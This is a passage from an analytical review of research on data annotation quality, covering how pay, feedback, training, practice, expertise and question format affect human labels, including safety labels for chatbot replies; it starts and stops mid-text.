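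Pay could explain much of the difference in conversation length. If the fee per conversation was flat, an external annotator who wrote 7.6 turns instead of 4.2, at nine minutes per turn, would have worked about 80% longer for the same money. An annotator on hourly pay is paid for the extra time. A flat fee also discourages extra searches and careful reading, unless the buyer can tell when annotators skip them and rejects the work. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that paying per conversation rewards quantity and can affect quality.

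The best evidence for feedback is that some external annotators misunderstood the order of the steps. Annotators were supposed to settle which passages were relevant before correcting the answer, because the answer had to rest on those passages. In the survey, all seven internal annotators put the steps in the right order, but even among the ten external annotators who had written over 100 conversations, three did not. Practice alone had not corrected them, though a researcher watching them work could have done so in minutes. The tool's automatic hints were meant to replace some of this contact with researchers, but external annotators rated the hints' importance at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 among internal annotators.

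Controlled experiments give mixed support for direct contact. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided crowdworkers into three groups with similar scores on a writing test. The crowdworkers wrote sentences that followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. One group worked without expert help. For the second, linguists studied each week's sentences and added guidelines to address weaknesses. The third had the same help and could also talk to the linguists on Slack.

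The new guidelines produced harder examples, on which models scored about 5 points lower. Adding Slack had no measurable effect on the data, but it raised the cost per example from 31% above the first group's to 59% above. This suggests that more conversation with experts doesn't always help. However, the linguists already emailed people in the second group to explain their mistakes, so the experiment compared two kinds of direct contact, whereas IBM's external annotators had none. IBM's task was also more complicated, with more steps to misunderstand.

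Who gives annotators feedback may matter more than how they receive it. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of writing reading-comprehension questions. One group received a tutorial and three rounds of feedback from experts, who also chose which workers could continue. On questions whose answers everyone agreed on, people beat a language model by 13.9 points, compared with 7.0 points for questions from an untrained group. In another group, crowdworkers took over the feedback and selection after the first round. People beat the model by 9.7 points on that group's questions, but against a second, stronger model their lead was smaller than on the untrained group's questions.

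The crowdworkers who graded questions also agreed with each other much less than the experts did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.65). An intermediary who does not fully understand a task might give similarly unreliable guidance. But Nangia and colleagues combined feedback with selection, and only a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the last round, so the effect of feedback alone cannot be determined from their experiment.

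Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that IBM's study was not an experiment. IBM could have isolated the effect of feedback by giving half of the external annotators direct access to the researchers while keeping their pay and instructions the same. It could have tested the effect of incentives similarly, by paying some of them by the hour.

### Letting one group write and the other review

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that external annotators write the conversations and internal annotators review and improve them. The external group produced about 5,000 conversations over the year and the internal group about 1,500. The researchers also suggest giving external annotators narrower tasks, such as writing an opening question that is too vague to answer, and letting internal annotators write the rest. Internal annotators' questions can also show where the instructions are unclear. IBM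 used these questions to improve the video tutorials for the external annotators, who often had the same problems.

Each review reportedly took 30 to 45 minutes. A rough estimate, using the midpoints of the reported times and allowing for rejections, is that the internal group needed about 121 minutes to write and review each accepted conversation of its own. Reviewing external conversations took about 54 minutes of internal time for each one accepted, so the same staff could deliver more than twice as many this way.

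Those conversations would be much shorter, however, so internal time per accepted turn would fall only from about 16 minutes to 13, assuming accepted external conversations were of average length. The time saved would be greater if short conversations were quicker to review, but IBM would also have to pay for the external work, including conversations its own reviewers later rejected.

Reviewers could improve an answer, but they could not replace a dull question or add a passage the writer had not looked for. After review, the accepted external conversations still averaged 3.4 edited answers, compared with 7.3 for the internal ones.

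IBM seems to have kept the writing in-house for its next public benchmark. In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) describe 666 conversations averaging eight turns. They thank by name the same annotators as in the earlier study, but do not thank the outside company. They warn that relying on so few people probably biased the conversations toward those individuals, which a larger external group might have reduced.

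## Whether training and practice improve annotators

IBM's internal annotators had more experience, were paid by the hour and received direct feedback, so their better work doesn't show the effect of teaching alone. Studies that follow the same annotators over time are better evidence of that effect. They suggest that people learn the rules of a task early, when someone explains their mistakes, and that later practice makes them faster and more confident but not clearly better. Agreement between annotators can even fall during a long project because they lose interest or a newcomer applies a different standard.

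The evidence is thin, partly because researchers rarely describe training. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a review of machine learning papers in social computing, found that only 11 of 74 mentioned training in which annotators got feedback or could discuss the task.

### What training can change

Training can change how well annotators understand the rules, how readily they say yes, and how careful they are. Suppose three annotators judge whether each of 200 texts criticises its subject, and 60 of them do. The first annotator has a low threshold and says yes to those 60 but also to 40 borderline texts that should be a no. The second misunderstands the rules and takes 40 sarcastic texts literally, mistaking 30 criticisms for praise and 10 compliments for criticism. The third knows the rules but is careless, and gets a random fifth of the texts wrong.

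| | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | Where the errors are | Agreement with own labels on a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 80% | 50% | Borderline texts, always a wrong "yes" | 100% |
| Misunderstood rule | 80% | 20% | Sarcastic texts only | 100% |
| Carelessness | 80% | 38% | All kinds of text, in both directions | 68% |

A trainer can't tell from accuracy alone which problem an annotator has. The trainer also needs to know how often the annotator says yes, which texts they get wrong and whether they give the same answer when they see a text again. Few studies publish all of this.

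### The same texts before and after a project

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each dialogue contained. Ten were experts (five psychologists and five communication specialists), and the other 15 were five teachers, five parents and five adolescents.

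Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. Each dialogue was labelled by one member of each of the five groups, and the repeated sets covered 150 dialogues in total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
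| Techniques marked per dialogue, experts | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Techniques marked per dialogue, non-experts | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Certainty, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |

The overall rise in agreement was not statistically significant. The experts' rise of about 0.02 was measured with only one pair of experts per dialogue, and the non-experts did not improve. Yet annotators in every group became more certain, so growing confidence is poor evidence that an annotator is getting better. Annotators may also have worked faster partly because they remembered the dialogues, which they had seen a few weeks before.

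The study measures practice more than initial training. Everyone attended a session on the definitions before labelling. After the first 30 dialogues, the researchers held another session to answer questions, but did not discuss any examples.

Non-experts' thresholds for marking a technique seem to have moved closer to experts'. Non-experts at first marked 0.62 more techniques per dialogue than experts did, but only 0.22 more by the end. Annotators may also have understood the categories better, since they used the vague category "liking" 25% less often and the more specific "labeling" 46% more often. Random carelessness would be unlikely to cause such a consistent shift. But without reference labels, nobody knows whether the new choices were more accurate.

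How carefully the annotators worked is harder to assess. When they relabeled dialogues after the project, their new labels matched their first set with an average alpha of only 0.44. Some of the changes may reflect learning and others noise, and one repetition isn't enough to tell them apart. Relabeling a few dialogues within days, before the annotators had time to learn much, would have given an estimate of the noise.

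Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether AI models did better with the later labels. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 30 labelled dialogues as examples and compared its answers with the annotators' majority labels on 800 others. The overlap was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.268 when fine-tuned on the early labels and 0.275 on the late ones. These gains are small, and they don't show that the late labels were more accurate. The same 25 people labelled the test dialogues after the question session, so the late labels may just have been closer to the habits they had settled into by then.

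### Short training

In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a larger gain among undergraduates from English programmes who checked GPT-4's answers to tricky questions. Five of them judged 20 practice answers as correct or incorrect and were right 81% of the time. After training, they averaged 90.2% on a test of 100 other answers. One person missed the 90% pass mark, and the other four averaged 92.5%.

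Chen and colleagues describe the 81% as the accuracy of a majority vote, but the accuracy of a majority vote on 20 items has to be a multiple of 5%. The figure fits the average accuracy of 100 individual judgements, which makes it comparable with the later scores.

The gain of 9 points could still be due to chance. The annotators' kappa of 0.56 on the practice items implies that they agreed on about 78% of them. They would have agreed on only 69% if their errors had been independent, so they tended to get the same items wrong, and their 100 judgements of 20 items contain less information than 100 independent judgements would. The standard error of the gain is about 6 points when this is taken into account. The 100 test items may also have been easier than the 20 practice items. Having half of the annotators start with one set and half with the other would have ruled out that explanation.

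Dropping the person who failed raised the final average by 2.3 points, so that part of the gain came from selection rather than learning. The averages with and without this person imply that they scored 81%, the same as the group's untrained average.

The four later scored 96.7% in the real work, but that score compares their labels with the same labels after checking and revision, so any mistake that nobody noticed counted as correct. The published figures also don't show whether the annotators had been too lenient with GPT-4, had misunderstood what counted as an error or had checked too little, so training could have improved any of these.

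Smaller studies suggest that feedback helps most at the start. For *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* (2016), two master's students in medicine labelled Chinese patient records in rounds and discussed their doubts with linguists after each one. Their agreement was low in the first round but above 96% in every later round. In *Abusive Span Detection for Vietnamese Narrative Texts* (2023), retraining raised agreement among three annotators from 76% to 80%. Both teams also revised their guidelines during training, so clearer rules may explain some of the improvement.

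Feedback may not help everyone. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students in political science labelled contributions to French citizen consultations. A third of the way through, four of them met to discuss difficulties and disagreements. Median accuracy at telling statements, premises and solutions apart then rose from 63% to 77%, but mean accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. If these are the median and mean of the five students' scores, at least three students reached 77% and the two lowest averaged below 50%.

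Practice alone seems to improve annotators less. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), the accuracy of students who labelled without help fell by 4 points between two rounds. Two other groups saw labels suggested by a model, and their accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. Those groups also agreed with each other much more than the unaided students did, partly because they tended to accept the suggestions, so a shared aid can raise agreement far more than practice does.

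### Teaching with a pass mark

Many crowdsourcing projects combine teaching with a test. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. The official rules are hard to guess. A sentence that calls someone a national official counts as evidence that she lives in that country, but one that calls her a city official doesn't count as evidence that she lives in that city. A careful worker who hasn't learned this rule will keep making the same mistake.

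In early pilots, workers saw the instructions and a single practice problem, and many misunderstood the task. The researchers tried removing people who failed test questions, but found this ineffective because it taught nobody the rules. They then introduced the rules one at a time, each with a question and immediate feedback. After that, workers took a six-question quiz and were dismissed if they failed it twice. The researchers judged that this worked better, but they were comparing successive pilots in which other things may have changed.

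Some workers still misunderstood the rules after passing. When the researchers later paired workers who disagreed and had them argue in a chat, average accuracy on the 23 difficult questions rose by 16.7 points. In 18% of the cases where workers changed their answer, they did so because they had learned something about the rules. In most of the other cases, they were persuaded by an argument about the particular sentence. This gain was measured on questions the workers had just discussed, so it reflects corrected answers rather than lasting skill.

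A pass mark can raise a group's average accuracy even if the training teaches nothing, because weaker candidates fail more often. Suppose half the candidates answer correctly 95% of the time and the other half 80%, and they have two attempts to get a perfect score on a six-question quiz. About 93% of the stronger candidates and 46% of the weaker ones will pass. Average accuracy is 87.5% among all candidates and 90.1% among those who pass. OpenAI's paid onboarding in 2020 and the experiment by Nangia and colleagues also combined teaching with selection.

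How much a test screens out weaker annotators depends on its rules, such as whether they can retake it. In *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019), annotators named objects in photographs aloud, using a fixed vocabulary. They trained on 80 images, saw a list of their errors after each one, and could repeat the training as often as they liked if they missed the accuracy targets. Before the researchers introduced this training, annotators had missed many objects because they didn't know the vocabulary. Afterwards they rarely used a wrong name. Since nobody was turned away, this is fairly good evidence of learning, although people who gave up would still have left the sample.

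The crowdworkers in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) also got immediate feedback, but needed only 50% accuracy on a trial text to qualify. *Re-TACRED* (2021) required a perfect score on a test before crowdworkers could label relations between people, places and organisations. Hidden control sentences still eliminated about 10% of them later. These workers had already shown that they could apply the rules, so many probably failed through carelessness, which an entry test can't predict.

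### Faster labels and falling agreement

People get faster as they learn, though speed is often taken as a sign of carelessness. Räbiger and colleagues cite earlier findings that the time per label falls quickly at first and then levels off, while labels become more reliable towards the end of a session.

Agreement between annotators can also fall over a longer project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked through seven batches. The typical time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

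Speed doesn't explain the decline. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and tweets they disagreed about had taken no less time than the others. Agreement did vary with how far apart in time the three students had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
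| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and view borderline cases similarly. They say the students labelled independently and could not see each other's labels.

The timing makes it doubtful that the students worked independently. At 10 to 20 seconds per tweet, a student who got ten tweets ahead would be two or three minutes ahead. If the three had only worked during the same afternoon, many gaps should be several minutes long. Instead, 901 tweets have gaps of under a minute and only 120 have gaps of 1 to 60 minutes. The students seem to have moved through the tweets in step, perhaps sitting together and talking, though timestamps can't confirm that.

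The agreement rates support the same conclusion. Agreement drops sharply after the first minute and is then the same for gaps of a few minutes as for gaps of several hours. If shared energy or mood were the cause, it should fall gradually as the gap grows. Without the 901 tweets, average kappa for the project would be about 0.68 instead of 0.76. The short gaps were probably concentrated in the early batches, where the average gap was less than a day, so the fall from 0.92 probably overstates how much the students' work deteriorated.

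Some of the decline may still be real. Later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread the last one over a month. Runs of identical labels also grew, from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 by the end, which the researchers interpret as labelling without paying attention. But given the final mix of labels, careful labelling of tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6. A student who came to favour one label would produce longer runs even while reading every tweet, so the increase could reflect a changed threshold for that label instead of less care.

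The researchers recommend having annotators label the same tweets together in real time, to bring agreement closer to 0.98. If the students' near-perfect agreement came from talking to each other, labeling together would raise agreement without showing that the labels were better. The researchers also recommend having annotators relabel a few tweets from the training set at the start of each batch. This is more useful because those tweets stay the same, so a change in the answers would have to come from the annotators.

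### A newcomer with a different threshold

Agreement can also fall suddenly when the team changes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), psychologists judged whether news articles and Reddit posts stigmatised people with mental illness. In one round, three annotators all agreed on 62% of 120 texts. In the next, a PhD student replaced one of the professors, and the rate fell to 39% of 150 texts.

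The texts and the decision rule also changed between the rounds, but the two annotators who stayed provide a check. They agreed with each other on 68% of texts before and 69% after. With three people and a yes-or-no question, either all three pairs agree on a text or exactly one pair does, so

share with full agreement = (sum of the three pairs' agreement rates − 1) / 2.

The new annotator agreed with the others on 54% and 55% of texts, while the professor had agreed with them on 70% and 85%. These two drops account for the entire fall in agreement.

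The newcomer said yes to 66.7% of the texts, and the other two to 30.0% and 24.7%. These shares and the agreement rates imply that, on average, the newcomer said yes and a colleague said no on about 42% of texts, while the reverse happened on only 3%. This pattern points to a low threshold for saying yes. Carelessness would have produced more disagreements in the other direction, since someone who said yes to a random two-thirds of the texts would have said no where a colleague said yes on about 9% of them.

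The two returning annotators had similar thresholds for calling a text stigmatising but often disagreed about which texts were. They gave different answers on 31% of texts, with one annotator alone saying yes to 18% and the other alone saying yes to 13%. Both said yes to only 12%. Cohen's kappa was 0.23 for this pair, and 0.19 and 0.24 for the newcomer paired with each of them. By that measure, the newcomer agreed with the returning annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

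A short session on borderline cases might have brought the newcomer's threshold into line, and full agreement would probably have recovered. But the labels might not have separated stigmatising texts from the rest much better, because the experienced pair had the same difficulty. Such thresholds matter when annotators flag harmful content or rate single answers, but much less when they must choose the better of two answers, because a habit of saying yes doesn't favour either one.

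## Crowdworkers, students and experts labelling the same texts

The studies of practice followed people whose knowledge of the subject stayed much the same. Other studies gave the same texts to groups with different levels of expertise. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, while experience means the amount of labelling someone has done. A lawyer, for example, has expertise in law but may never have labelled anything. On simple questions about short texts, a few crowdworkers together roughly matched an expert. The gap was usually wider on harder tasks, but experts made mistakes on them too, and the form of the question sometimes mattered as much as who answered it.

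### Simple questions about short texts

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues collected ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers for five language tasks that experts had already labelled. All 21,690 labels cost about $26.

In the easiest task, crowdworkers read passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority label matched the reference label on 176 of 177 passages. In the remaining passage, the reference wrongly labelled an Egyptian president visiting Libya as the head of a company, and nine of the ten crowdworkers disagreed with it. On a second task, deciding which of two events came first, the majority label was 94% accurate.

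The crowd did less well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ten crowdworkers together reached 89.7% accuracy, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items in various parts of the dataset. If the experts' errors were independent, that level of agreement means each expert was right about 95% to 98% of the time, which puts the ten crowdworkers about 6 to 8 points behind a single expert in accuracy. Snow and colleagues narrowed the gap by about 4 points by estimating each crowdworker's error rates from items with known answers and weighting the votes accordingly.

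The fullest comparison used 100 news headlines, which people scored for six emotions and for how positive they were overall. One expert's scores correlated at 0.60 on average with the mean of the other experts' scores. (One table in the paper gives 0.58, but its own rows average 0.60.) For a single crowdworker, the correlation was 0.43. Averaging the scores of four crowdworkers raised it to 0.61, and averaging ten raised it to 0.69. Matching an expert took two crowdworkers for anger and nine for surprise, while ten fell slightly short for fear.

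Random error would produce roughly this improvement. If one crowdworker's correlation with the experts is r₁, and any two crowdworkers have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of n crowdworkers has a correlation of

r₁ × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ).

With r₁ at 0.43, the result for ten crowdworkers implies that ρ is about 0.32. The formula then predicts 0.62 for four, close to the observed 0.61. It also implies that adding more crowdworkers cannot raise the result above about 0.76, because averaging does not remove differences from the experts that the crowdworkers share. Equating four crowdworkers with one expert slightly overstates the crowd's performance, since it compares an average with an individual, and averaging several experts would have improved their scores too.

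### Varying skill and difficulty together

*Rethinking Annotation* (Yoo, Putri and colleagues, 2022) came closest to separating the annotator's skill from the difficulty of the work. The researchers recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian at basic, intermediate or advanced level, along with three native speakers of each language. Half the learners could use a dictionary and half saw a machine translation. Each task had 120 items per language, sorted into five levels of difficulty by vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Sorting items this way avoids the circularity of measuring difficulty by disagreement, though Chew and colleagues found that such text features predicted errors only weakly.

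| Accuracy | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | 70% | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| Mark the names in this text | 80% | 85% | 78% | 90% |
| Find the answer in this passage | 66% | 79% | 77% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 70% | 64% | 66% | 76% |

(For names and passages, the figures are F1 scores.)

Native speakers averaged 85% accuracy and learners 75%. This 10-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap between the native speakers' best and worst tasks. Native speakers were less accurate on sentence pairs than intermediate learners were on every other task, so they could rank below intermediate learners if they labelled a larger share of the sentence pairs.

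Intermediate language learners scored about 6 points higher than basic learners on average, but advanced learners did no better than intermediate ones. Basic learners tended to fail on the difficult texts, while the other two groups were about equally accurate at every level of difficulty.

The choice of aid affected learners' accuracy about as much as moving from basic to intermediate fluency. Learners of Korean were right 78% of the time with dictionaries and 71% with translations, and learners of Indonesian 81% and 71%. Learners of English did better with translations, at 78% against 72% with dictionaries. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this was because machine translation was more reliable for English.

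Each combination of language, aid and pair of tasks had only one learner at each level, so every learner average in the table comes from just six people. Basic learners' surprising lead on sentence pairs may simply reflect which six people were in that group.

Majority voting helps separate individual annotators' errors from shared ones. On sentence pairs, a single learner got about 40 of 120 items wrong, while the majority vote of six learners got 27 wrong. A single native speaker got 29 wrong, and the majority vote of three got 28. Voting therefore removed most of the learners' extra mistakes but almost none of the native speakers' mistakes, which suggests that the native speakers kept failing on the same items.

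Some of those items had doubtful reference labels. In one, the first sentence described people standing at a street corner in France, the second described some people touring a factory, and the reference label was "contradiction". Both learners and native speakers chose "neutral", since the two sentences could describe different people. The reference labels for the Korean film reviews came from star ratings, which readers cannot always guess from the text alone. Other failures came from a lack of knowledge. An Indonesian question used a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" but here meant a religion. All the native speakers found the answer and all the learners missed it.

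Yoo and colleagues also estimated how training on the learners' labels would affect a model. They had too few real labels for this, so they took 10,000 items from existing training sets and replaced the labels with random ones that followed the distribution of the learners' majority labels. Models trained on these labels reached 94% of the performance of models trained on the originals. This probably overstates how well real learner labels would work, because random replacement spreads errors evenly over the items. Real learners make mistakes on hard texts and unfamiliar idioms, and a model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

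### Tasks that depend on shared rules

Some tasks are hard because people must agree on a convention, even if everyone understands the text. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simple task, annotators recorded whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the food, service, ambience, price or restaurant as a whole. In the harder task, they also highlighted the exact words that named what was being judged.

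Three students and three crowdworkers labelled each sentence in each task. The language model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled each sentence five times. The expert, a doctoral student, corrected existing labels instead of labelling from scratch. The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote, used them to train or prompt four models, and tested those models on 924 other sentences.

| F1 score | Simple task: agreement | Simple task: resulting models | Highlighting: agreement | Highlighting: resulting models |
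|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 82.1 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Students | 63.4 | 82.2 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 62.5 |
| Expert | – | 82.7 | – | 65.1 |

The crowdworkers' higher agreement on the simple task is misleading. Two students had misread the guidelines and marked every unmentioned category as neutral, which lowered student agreement to about 51 in two of the five batches. In the other three, agreement was 82.7 among students and 78.3 among crowdworkers. The researchers had also added a warning about this mistake to the crowdworkers' instructions. The error did little harm to the resulting models, presumably because the other annotators outvoted the two students.

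On the simple task, the models' average score varied by less than a point depending on who supplied the labels. On the highlighting task, it varied by 8 points. Crowdworkers often highlighted too many words, marked fragments of sentences or split one phrase into several. The voting rule made this worse because it counted two labels as the same only if the highlighted words matched exactly. If three people highlighted "waiter", "the waiter" and "friendly waiter", the rule discarded all three labels. The crowd's final dataset had 1,040 labels, compared with 1,426 in the expert's. A rule that accepted overlapping highlights might have made up some of the difference.

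Labelling experience does not explain why students did better at highlighting. Eight of the 15 students on that task had never labelled anything before, compared with four of the 15 crowdworkers. The groups differed in other ways, though. Students worked for course credit, while crowdworkers earned £9 an hour.

Experts also had to agree on how to label the texts. Two people experienced in this kind of analysis labelled the test sentences, and their agreement on highlighting rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last as they discussed disagreements and refined the rules. The expert who corrected the training labels followed the updated guidelines and had helped to produce the original dataset. Models trained on those labels may therefore have scored well partly because they learned the test set's labelling conventions.

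Gemma 3's near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the model was compared with itself. Models that used Gemma 3's labels did about as well as those that used the students' labels.

People using a seven-point scale also need a shared idea of what deserves a 5. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) wanted scores for the clarity and informativeness of 300 short explanations of why, for example, a political claim was false or a post was hateful. They first used American crowdworkers who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with a 98% approval rate. Agreement among these workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139.

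They then turned to graduate research assistants. Each candidate saw examples of low, moderate and high quality, then had to rate five explanations as low, moderate or high on both qualities, with at least nine of the ten ratings correct. Those who failed could train again and retake the test. Seven of eight candidates eventually passed, and their alpha was 0.721.

The test can explain little of that rise, since it excluded only one person. But Huang and colleagues changed the population, the training and the working relationship all at once, so the training may not deserve the credit either. Carelessness could account for the crowd's result by itself. Suppose careful crowdworkers agreed with each other as well as the assistants did, and the rest gave random scores with the same overall mix. If s is the share of careful labels, then

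α ≈ s² × 0.721,

because two labels agree beyond chance only when both are careful. Alpha falls to 0.139 when s is 44%. A shared scale also raises agreement without making anyone a better judge. No independent reference exists to show how much better the assistants' scores were.

### Experts and the form of the question

Translation requires knowledge that most people lack, and *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested how much that knowledge matters when rating translations. The study used ten translations of the same news articles in each of two language pairs, some by people and some by machines. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored sentences on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error and its severity, which the researchers converted into penalty points. Comparing the two sets of 0 to 6 scores shows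 the effect of changing the annotators, and comparing the professionals' scores with the penalty points shows the effect of changing the question.

| | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German: human translations | 5.04 to 5.31 | 4.32 to 5.16 | 0.75 to 1.41 |
| English to German: machine translations | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 | 2.02 to 2.99 |
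| Chinese to English: human translations | 5.03 to 5.09 | 4.29 to 4.34 | 3.43 to 3.62 |
| Chinese to English: machine translations | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 | 5.03 to 5.85 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers scored nearly every translation at about 5 and ranked a machine translation system first for Chinese. Here, who rated the translations affected the ranking more than what they were asked to do. The professionals' two methods produced almost the same ranking, with rank correlations of 0.99 or higher. The crowdworkers' ranking correlated with the one from the professionals' penalty points at 0.90 for German but only about 0.3 for Chinese.

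The design also favoured the professionals. Three of them rated each sentence, compared with one crowdworker, and each professional judged all ten translations of the same documents. Qualified people did worse without these advantages in the translation contest that supplied the texts. Researchers and translators had rated the German translations there from 0 to 100, but they produced fewer than one usable rating for every two sentences, and the ratings for different systems covered different documents. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with the penalty points, compared with 0.90 for the crowdworkers' ranking.

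Crowd ratings may have been more useful when machine translations were worse. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the research supporting crowd ratings used older systems and may not apply to better ones. A crowdworker can spot a garbled sentence, but it may take a translator to notice that a fluent one has changed the meaning. The same concern applies to feedback on chatbots as their answers improve. It is also consistent with the results on medical abstracts described earlier, where expert labels helped most on the hardest items.

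Changing the question made a large difference in legal work, even though every annotator was an expert. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement. For each task, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in precision, depth of analysis and four other respects. The lawyers alternated from task to task between choosing the better answer in each pair and scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written.

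When lawyers compared two answers, their choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores matched it only 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The rubrics seem to have been too coarse to distinguish the answers, since two answers of different intended quality got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

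Pooling the lawyers' judgements widened the difference between pairwise comparison and rubric scoring. When comparing pairs, the lawyers as a group preferred the excellent answers to the intermediate ones in 29 of the 30 tasks. Their average rubric scores favoured the excellent answers in only 17, because adding annotators does not help to detect a distinction that the rubric leaves out.

The 66.9% is an imperfect measure of the lawyers' accuracy because the intended order came from the instructions to the model, and an answer written to be "good" may sometimes have been better than its "excellent" counterpart. The excellent answers were also longer, so always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. This also complicates the results for AI graders. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the order in 89% of comparisons, but in only 46.5% when it used rubrics.

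Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

where L is the advantage from length, in percentage points, and Q is the advantage from everything else. L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original lead over chance went with length. With length balanced, they would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The comparison is rough, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Longer answers may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of L reflects good judgement.

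Lawyers with up to seven years in practice matched the intended order in about 74% of comparisons, those with 8 to 15 years in about 68%, and those with 20 or more in 56%. The last figure is uncertain because the most senior group had only seven lawyers. If it is accurate, senior lawyers may have been worse at this task, or they may have valued different qualities from those in the model's instructions. They may also have been less impressed by length, which would have lowered their score on these pairs even if their judgement was better. Repeating the reversed-length comparisons with enough lawyers at each level of seniority would help distinguish these explanations.

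## Safety labels, where annotators may disagree without error

It is harder to prove that a safety label is wrong than that a translation is wrong, because a translator can usually point to the mistaken word. In one test conversation, a user asked a chatbot why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. Trust and safety experts labelled the reply unsafe, while 70 of 104 crowdworkers labelled it safe.

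Those 70 people made an error if the experts' label is the reference, but they may have understood the reply and considered an awkward deflection harmless. Whether that makes their labels inaccurate depends on why the developer asked for them.

### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to label. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the authority role, they decide on behalf of a population, and the designers accept the result even if they disagree with it.

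Suppose staff call the reply about Asian people unsafe and a contract annotator calls it safe. In the extension role, the annotator is wrong, because the staff's view is the standard. In the evidence role, the label may be informative, because an annotator who often hears such remarks may know better than the staff how much the reply would hurt, though the annotator could also be mistaken. In the authority role, the annotator may be right, and the staff have no standing to overrule the label. Coyne adds that only a random or representative group has this authority, and only if the developer has agreed to follow the group's decisions.

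The roles also call for different quality checks:

| Role | Who should label | Suitable checks | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' choices | Designers' own labels, agreement between annotators | Usually one label per item |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | Usually one label per item |
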